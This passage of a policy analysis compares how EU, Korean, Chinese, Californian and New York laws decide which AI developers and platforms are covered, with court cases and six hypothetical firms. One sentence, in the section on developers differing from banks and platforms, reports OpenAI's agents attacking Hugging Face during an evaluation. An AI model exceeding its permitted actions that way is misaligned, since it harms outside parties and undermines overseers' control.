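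Although the rule is based on a user count, the decision took a long time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March. The Commission decided five months after that target, by which time the reported figure had risen to 159 million. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the three services until January 2027 to comply, at least 14 months after OpenAI reported its October figure.

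The Act's top tier covers only platforms and search engines, so this delay probably came from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is rather than from its number of users. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that three years earlier they had already examined how the Commission could designate ChatGPT.

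OpenAI may not publish its first risk assessment of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act until spring 2028. The first audit can take up to a year from the date the duties begin, and the company then has three months to publish the documents.

Designation also covers only part of what an AI safety-assurance duty would have to cover. It applies to ChatGPT as a service, not to OpenAI's research or to models that nobody outside the company uses. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model built into a designated service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless it has significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Those risks would probably include help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model, so OpenAI should still have to assess them under the AI Act.

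### The challenges by Zalando and Amazon

The online retailers Zalando and Amazon asked the EU's General Court to cancel their designations. Both lost in 2025 and said they would appeal.

In a case decided in September, Zalando disputed how the Commission counted its users. Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its website. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Act, so Zalando argued that only the customers reached by that activity should count. It estimated them at about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of the value of sales. The Commission counted all of the website's users, more than 83 million. The court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' offers. It also rejected the company's arguments that the rules were too uncertain and treated it unequally.

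The same reasoning could help with AI laws that count training compute. South Korea's draft notice lets a company leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to its AI's performance. Under a rule like the one in Zalando's case, a company that could not separate that computation from the rest would have to count all the computation. This would give developers a reason to keep good records. If the rule instead let them leave out computation whenever its contribution was unclear, they would benefit from keeping poor records.

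Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not create the systemic risks the Act is meant to address, and that the extra duties violated its freedom to conduct a business and its right to equal treatment. In November the court accepted that the duties interfere with that freedom but found the interference justified because marketplaces can expose very large numbers of people to illegal products. It also found that lawmakers may treat all platforms above a certain size alike.

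The judgment gives some support to simple thresholds. EU lawmakers need not prove that every company above a threshold is dangerous, as long as size is reasonably connected to the risk. Training compute and research spending are probably connected to the risks of advanced AI in this way, and revenue is probably connected less strongly.

### What designation gives and what it costs

A designated company, its customers and its competitors all know that it is covered, which removes the problem of "null compliance" for every company on the list. The company may still not know what it has to do. MetLife, for example, learned that it was covered before the Federal Reserve had written its specific standards. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because the duties are already in the law when the Commission designates a company.

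Designation also sets a start date. With four months' notice, as in the EU, company A would have time to write a framework and hire staff. Under New York's law, by contrast, it owes the full duties on the day it qualifies.

A formal decision also gives the company something to appeal. Without one, a company that believes a law does not apply to it may have to ignore the law and risk a fine to find out whether it is right. The public benefits too, because the regulator has to give reasons that a court can test, and those reasons turned out to be weak in MetLife's case.

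Delay is the main drawback, as the MetLife and ChatGPT cases show. Some of the delay comes from procedures that protect companies, so lawmakers cannot remove all of it without making mistakes more likely. They could, however, give the regulator a deadline. The Digital Services Act gives companies a deadline to comply after designation, but the Commission could take ten months to designate a service whose own figures were far above the threshold.

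Litigation is harder to compare across two legal systems, and there are only three rulings. Still, the two designations based on a number survived, and the one based on an assessment of danger did not. A plausible reason is that MetLife could dispute whether it was dangerous at all, whereas Zalando could dispute how many people to count. A regulator that designated an AI developer because its models might cause a catastrophe would find it even harder to estimate the losses, since there are few past cases to learn from.

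Companies may also try to stay below the line or get off the list. Whether this matters depends on what they have to give up. To get off the list, GE Capital had to shrink and simplify its business, which made it less dangerous to the financial system. A platform that sheds users loses revenue, but it could instead count them conservatively, because designation usually starts with the company's own figures. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives a combined total of 262.9 million users for the three new services, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which leaves about 104 million for the last two. Since each declared at least 45 million, neither can have declared more than about 59 million, and a somewhat different counting method might have kept either off the list.

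An AI developer that trains efficiently can stay below a compute threshold at much less cost, and without becoming any safer.

### Where AI developers differ from banks and platforms

The Council worries about companies failing, but an AI developer may be most dangerous when its research succeeds, and it may be financially healthy then. Debt and access to cash would therefore indicate little about the risk, and even a developer's size indicates only how much it can spend on research.

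The number of users is also a poor measure of an AI model's risk, because a model can be dangerous without any public users. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. For online platforms, though, audience size is a reasonable measure of risk, because illegal content does more harm when more people see it.

Financial regulators start with far more information than an AI regulator would. The Council could carry out the first two stages of its review using public accounts and reports that companies had already filed with other agencies. No agency has decades of comparable data on AI developers. An AI regulator would first need companies to register, as New York now requires, or to report their compute and research spending.

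The activities-based alternative also depends on existing regulators. If the Council finds that a kind of lending is risky, it can ask the agencies that supervise the lenders to act. Few countries have an agency that supervises the training of AI models, so if a regulator left AI developers to other agencies, none of them might have the power to act.

Speed also matters more for AI, because a developer may release several generations of models during a 17-month review. This favors listing companies rather than individual models, since a company stays on the list when it replaces its models. There are also few enough frontier developers that a regulator could designate them all at once, which would answer much of the Council's concern about giving unlisted competitors an advantage.

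A new laboratory could still reach the frontier before the regulator had finished reviewing it. Combining designation with an automatic threshold, as the EU's AI Act does for models, would reduce this gap in coverage. A law could also impose temporary duties on a company from the day the regulator opens a review, and end them if the regulator does not decide within a few months.

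## Six developers tested against each law

A firm's duties depend on the wording of each law, whether or not there is an official list. The six invented firms below differ in training compute, revenue and what they do with their models. The laws of South Korea, the European Union, China, California and New York treat them very differently.

1. The large laboratory has $10 billion in annual revenue and sells access to a new, state-of-the-art model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
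2. The open-weight laboratory, based outside all five jurisdictions, earns $200 million a year from AI. Anyone can download its model, which it trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
3. The fine-tuner is a start-up that trains the open-weight model further with 10^23 FLOP (about $110,000 of chip time at $2 an hour) and offers the result as a public chatbot.
4. The distiller uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a general-purpose model on the outputs of a much stronger one. It also runs a public chatbot.
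5. The medical software company builds a product for hospitals on the large laboratory's model, which it leaves unchanged.
6. The private laboratory has $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which only its own staff use.

We assume that the first five developers do business in all five jurisdictions, all the models date from 2026, and New York's Act has taken effect. In the table, "covered" means that a firm owes duties, even light ones, as a developer or provider under the main law described earlier.

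| Firm | South Korea | European Union | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large laboratory | Covered: Article 32 and the decree's three conditions | Covered: Articles 53 and 55 | Covered: Article 17, public service | Covered, full duties: large frontier developer | Covered, full duties and registration: large frontier developer |
| 2. Open-weight laboratory | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Covered: Articles 53 and 55, above 10^25 FLOP | Unclear: whether a download is a "service" under Article 2 | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP |
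| 3. Fine-tuner | Not covered: total below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered: the one-third test for modifiers | Covered: Article 17, on the broad reading | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP |
| 4. Distiller | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Covered by Article 53; Article 55 depends on the compute count or designation | Covered: Article 17, on the broad reading | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered: below 10^26 FLOP |
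| 5. Medical software company | Unclear: "AI business operator" in Article 32 | Not covered by the model duties: not the model's provider | Unclear: "the public" in Article 2 | Not covered: has trained no frontier model | Not covered: has trained no frontier model |
| 6. Private laboratory | Unclear: "provides" in the definition of an operator | Unclear: whether the model is on the market | Not covered: Article 2 excludes internal use | Covered, light duties: "has trained" a frontier model | Unclear: "in whole or in part" in New York |

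Only the large laboratory owes duties everywhere, and no other firm clearly owes them in more than two places. The six cells marked "unclear" depend on the meaning of words such as "provide" and "public", or on where a firm works, not on a compute threshold. The figures in the example are at least a factor of two from every threshold, so ordinary measurement error would not change the answers. A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would make more cells unclear.

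Even the large laboratory's position in South Korea is clear only because the example assumes its model is state of the art. If newer models had overtaken it, that cell would be unclear too.

### Open weights and the start-up that builds on them

Of the five laws, only the European Union's clearly applies to the open-weight laboratory. The laboratory trained its model with three times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it loses the open-source exemption. It must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and appoint a representative in the EU.

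South Korea does not require a safety assessment from the laboratory, but it probably does require a local representative, because the laboratory's AI revenue is about 30 times the threshold for that requirement. The ministry would therefore have a contact at a company that has no duties under Article 32.

In China, the laboratory has to file if people on the mainland can use its chatbot or programming interface. If they can only download the model, the Cyberspace Administration or a court would have to decide whether a download counts as a service.

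The fine-tuner has to file because it runs a public chatbot, but it can use China's shorter registration procedure only if somebody has already filed the underlying model. A start-up that spent $110,000 on fine-tuning may therefore have to prepare the full safety assessment, even though the laboratory that spent about $34 million on chip time prepares nothing.

Elsewhere, the fine-tuner is far from any threshold. The European test for a modifier is a third of the original model's total compute, and the fine-tuner would need 100 times as much compute to reach it. But that test is only indicative, and if the Commission ruled on a start-up that had removed a model's safeguards, other small modifiers would know what to expect.

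### The distilled model

The distiller owes documentation in the EU because its model is general-purpose and well above the indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If it follows the EU's voluntary code, only the transparency and copyright chapters apply to it, according to the South Korean AI Safety Institute's (2026) announcement of its Korean guide to the code.

The distiller may also owe a risk assessment, depending partly on whether its compute figure already includes generating the training data. The Commission expects the figure to include this compute for private synthetic data. If the stronger model has 400 billion parameters, it uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so generating a little over 6 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the distiller's figure would bring the total to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the figure already includes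 it, the total is only half the threshold.

The distiller also can't be sure whether the Commission will designate the model for its capabilities, but it would owe no extra duties until it learned of the decision.

Under California's law, whether a small model is covered may depend on how it was made. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes in a model's compute the original training run and any later "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the large laboratory removes half the parameters of its own model and retrains the rest, the smaller version arguably keeps the original count of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and remains a frontier model. If the laboratory instead trains a new small model on the large one's outputs, the count starts from zero. The two small models could be equally capable, but the laboratory would have to apply its published framework only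 to the one cut down from the original.

### The medical product

California and New York exclude the medical software company because it has trained no frontier model. Their laws rely on the large laboratory to assess the model, which leaves dangers that come from the product unaddressed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fault in the company's own code therefore falls under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

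If the company did modify the model, the large laboratory might have to report a critical safety incident that it could not fully explain. When Governor Hochul signed New York's original version, she said that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated company has modified its model (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This is fair to the developer, but it does not oblige the medical company to supply the missing facts.

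The EU's model duties also apply only to the large laboratory, which must tell the medical company about the model's capabilities and limits. The company may have separate duties as the provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes many medical devices.

In South Korea, the first open question is whether Article 32 applies to the company at all. Like company B in the earlier example, the company may owe the duty if Article 32 covers finished systems, but not if it covers only models, as BSA has asked. The ministry could settle this in the final notice.

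The second question is whether the product is high-impact AI, which would bring separate risk-management duties. The Act lists medical devices, but the ministry's January guideline includes only those in the highest-risk class and healthcare services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene. The decree also exempts digital medical products from some or all of these duties if they comply with the medical laws. Park concludes that the ministry's changes largely exclude products in which a person makes the final decision. A tool that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm would probably be exempt, while one that adjusts treatment by itself might not be.

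The company can ask the ministry about the second question. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a formal confirmation procedure that can draw on an expert committee. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026 that the government was revising the guideline, so the answer may not last.

Whether China's rules apply depends on who can use the product. It is a public service if patients can open an account, but if only doctors at client hospitals can use it, the company can argue, like company B, that those doctors are not "the public". The national standard lists inaccurate answers in medical services among its 31 risks, which suggests that its drafters expected such services to file, but it does not specify which users make a service public.

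### The laboratory that keeps its model

The private laboratory has more unclear cells than any other developer, and one change in its business can move two of them in opposite directions. Suppose its $100 million in revenue comes from selling European and Korean clients market forecasts generated by its model. The clients never use the model itself.

The Commission would treat the model as being on the market because it would be essential to a service sold in the EU, so the laboratory would owe the full systemic-risk duties. In South Korea, the ministry's guideline takes the opposite approach. According to Park, it excludes businesses from the category of use operators if they supply the *results* of using AI or use AI internally to develop their own products.

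The answer for Korea remains unclear because the ministry wrote that interpretation for high-impact AI, and it does not bind the courts. A court could also decide that a firm "provides" AI when its customers pay for everything the AI writes. The case for exemption would be much stronger in both places if nobody outside the laboratory received even the AI's output.

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The laboratory owes nothing under the Act if its computers and staff are all in Texas, but it is probably covered if its researchers in Manhattan use the model every day. If one employee logs in from New York on a business trip, only a court or a rule from the state's new office could settle whether that counts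 as "in part".

California's definition of a frontier developer contains no such limit on where training happens, so the laboratory qualified when it started training, but its duties are slight. It does not have to report on the model until deployment, which under SB 53 excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. The laboratory must report critical safety incidents, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. Otherwise, it mainly has to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

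AB 1, the bill introduced in California this December, would change the Californian result for two of the six developers. The private laboratory would become a large developer if its training spending fell within one year, because chip time alone cost about $225 million, more than double the bill's threshold for yearly research spending. The open-weight laboratory would become a frontier developer because training its model took more than 10^25 FLOP. The distiller would still have no duties.

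### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer

A regulator can learn in four ways which firms a law covers. Under self-assessment, a firm applies the test itself and starts to comply. Under notification, it also tells the regulator, usually about a particular model. Registration requires a firm to file before it may operate, and can produce a public list. Under designation, the regulator applies the test and names the firm or model.

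| Method | Main example | If a covered firm is missed | If an exempt firm is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | California | The public bears the danger; the firm risks a penalty if somebody finds out | The firm pays for work it does not owe |
| Notification | EU models above 10^25 FLOP | The firm risks a fine and backdated duties | The firm must comply until the Commission accepts its arguments |
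| Registration | New York's large developers; China's public services | The firm risks daily fines in New York or suspension in China | The firm pays for an unnecessary filing and, in New York, a share of the office's costs |
| Designation | EU models below 10^25 FLOP | The public bears the danger; the firm has broken no rule | The firm must comply until the regulator or a court reverses the decision |

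Under self-assessment, a firm must resolve its own doubts about whether a law covers it. In South Korea, where operators must first judge whether their AI is high-impact, Jo Byeo-ri reported for the *Electronic Times* that companies were still confused about the criteria eight months after the Act took effect. By September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the duty to disclose the use of AI. California offers little protection for honest mistakes about coverage. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it provides no such defence for failing to publish a framework.

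When a firm is unsure whether a law covers it, its decision to comply depends on the penalty. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is covered, and expects that if it is, the regulator will discover any breach and impose the maximum fine. In South Korea, where the maximum is about $20,000, the expected fine is $10,000, which could be less than the cost of legal advice. In New York, a year without registering would cost $365,000, so the expected fine is about $180,000. In the EU, the large laboratory's maximum is 3 per cent of $10 billion, so the expected fine is $150 million. An unsure firm would therefore rather comply in the EU, but may do nothing in South Korea unless it fears a suspension order.

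Notification places most of the risk on the firm, which also holds most of the evidence. This is reasonable for training compute, since the developer has the records and officials do not. It is less reasonable for a comparison with other firms' models, because a developer may know little about its competitors' unreleased systems, whereas a regulator that receives reports from all developers can compare their models.

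South Korea's Article 32 leaves even this comparison to the operator, which must decide whether its technology is state of the art. It would be better for the operator to notify the ministry once it passes the compute threshold, and for the ministry to decide on the other two conditions. The ministry would then be responsible for any mistakes in judging those conditions, and the operator for any mistakes in calculating its compute.

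Registration works best when the firm can check its status early, because a New York developer that learns its status late is already in breach. The state's registration clause (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*) also has no procedure for leaving the list. If the large laboratory's revenue collapsed, its name might stay on the list until its two-year statement expired, or perhaps longer. Customers would then think it still owed the full duties.

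China's filing process moves part of the risk to the regulator, because officials test the service before approving it. If an approved chatbot later proves unsafe, the provider can point out that two levels of government examined it. But the provider still bears the risk of wrongly deciding that it doesn't need to file.

Under each method, officials could miss the private laboratory or learn of it late. California relies on the laboratory to recognise that the law covers it, and may first hear of it when it reports an accident. EU officials would hear of the model before training only if the laboratory accepted that the law applied to its internal use. New York's register leaves the laboratory out because its revenue is too low. A regulator that designated firms would have to discover a model that nobody outside the company had used. Officials would get the earliest warning about such a laboratory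 from a duty to notify that begins with training, whatever the firm's revenue or plans to sell.

### What each kind of disclosure needs

Laws also differ in which documents they require. A company-wide framework describes how a developer manages risk in general. A model report describes one model and the results of its tests. A confidential filing gives officials information that the public does not see. The large laboratory would have to produce a different set in each place:

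| Law | Company-wide framework | Report for each model | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not published | Not published | Results of its risk management, sent to the minister |
| European Union | Summary published where necessary, if it signs the code | Summary published where necessary, if it signs the code; training-data summary always published | Full framework and reports, if it signs the code; technical documentation on request |
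| China | None | None published | Safety assessment, test questions, keywords and test accounts |
| California | Published | Published at release | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | Published | Published at release | Summaries of risks from internal use |

A framework is a set of promises about how an organisation will behave, so it suits a law that selects companies. The law must first identify the company that has to keep those promises. If the large laboratory sold its model, the framework would still describe the laboratory's staff and procedures, and the buyer's customers would learn nothing from it about how the buyer manages risk.

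Suppose a parent company with $10 billion in revenue owns two laboratories that have each trained a frontier model. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so each laboratory is a large frontier developer and must have a framework. The statute does not specify whether they can share one. A shared document would be useful only if both laboratories followed it and readers could tell who was responsible at each.

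A model report suits a law that selects models, and it requires a definition of when a new version counts as a new model. The details in California's report, such as a model's intended uses, can differ between versions. The medical software company, for example, needs to know whether the version in its product is intended for clinical use, and a report on last year's version may be wrong about the current one.

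Suppose the large laboratory releases three versions from one main training run, and only the third can plan a serious cyberattack. The EU treats them as one model, so a signatory to the code would update one Model Report. In California, the laboratory would publish a report for the first version and another for each later version that is a substantial modification. It could publish one, two or three reports, depending on how its company-wide framework defines "substantial". A law that required only model reports, and no framework, would have to define a substantial change itself.

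SB 53 lets a developer include its model report in a longer document, such as the system card that laboratories often publish with a new model.

For the open-weight laboratory, the model report is more useful than the framework. Once somebody downloads the model, the laboratory's promises to monitor users or correct faults no longer help with that copy. The reported test results and known limitations remain useful because they describe the parameters themselves. The EU's code calls for both documents, though the two may largely repeat each other if a laboratory has only one model.

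Confidential filing suits China's law because the law applies to particular services offered to the public. Officials receive test accounts for the service, so they can examine the product as well as the paperwork. Requiring providers to publish a short summary of their test results would give the public more information than the filing number alone, without exposing the test questions.

A confidential filing can also work with the other scope rules, and it suits unreleased models best. Publishing the weaknesses of an internal model could help someone steal or misuse it, and outsiders could not test the claims anyway. California limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need for them. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined report on critical safety incidents each year. There are so few frontier developers that readers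 may be able to guess which company is involved unless the report is too vague to teach them much.

That yearly report does not have to include anything from the summaries of internal risk, which California requires only from large developers. The private laboratory's only model is an internal one, but the laboratory would not have to submit these summaries to the state unless its revenue grew to more than five times its present level.
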